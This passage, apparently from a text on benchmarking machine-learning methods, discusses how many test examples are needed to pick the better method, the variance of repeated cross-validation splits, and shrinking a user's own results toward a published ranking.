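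| 1,000 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 99% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they leave out the variation between training runs. With 200 examples, a user would choose the worse method about one time in three, but would lose only 1 point. If the true gap were 5 points, 200 examples would nearly always be enough to find it. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a mediocre one wins by luck, so a published ranking is useful for deciding which few to test.

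Repeating the splits makes each estimate more precise. If one random split gives a variance of $\sigma^2$ and the results of two splits have a covariance of $\tau$, the average of $K$ splits has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau.$$

More splits reduce only the first term, because they all reuse the same data. A common approximation sets $\tau$ to $\sigma^2$ times the share of data held out for testing. With a fifth held out, 20 splits should then be as precise as one split with a test set about four times as large. Eve and colleagues found larger gains on real data, in the best case matching a test set about 11 times as large. They also developed a way to estimate from the first few splits whether more would be worthwhile.

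Using 20 splits requires training every candidate 20 times, which is impractical for the slowest methods. Bagnall and colleagues could not get unbiased estimates from the training data even once for ST and COTE, because this required too much computation. The splits also have to resemble the intended use, for example by holding out whole hospitals, even if this leaves fewer independent tests.

A user can combine the published ranking with their own results by using the shrinkage formula for small subgroups. Suppose A leads B by 1 point on average in a benchmark, the true lead varies between datasets with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the user's cross-validation puts B ahead by 1 point. With 200 examples, the user's result gets a weight of 0.44, and the combined estimate still puts A ahead, by 0.1 points. With 2,000 examples, the weight rises to 0.89, and the combined estimate puts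 B ahead by 0.8 points.
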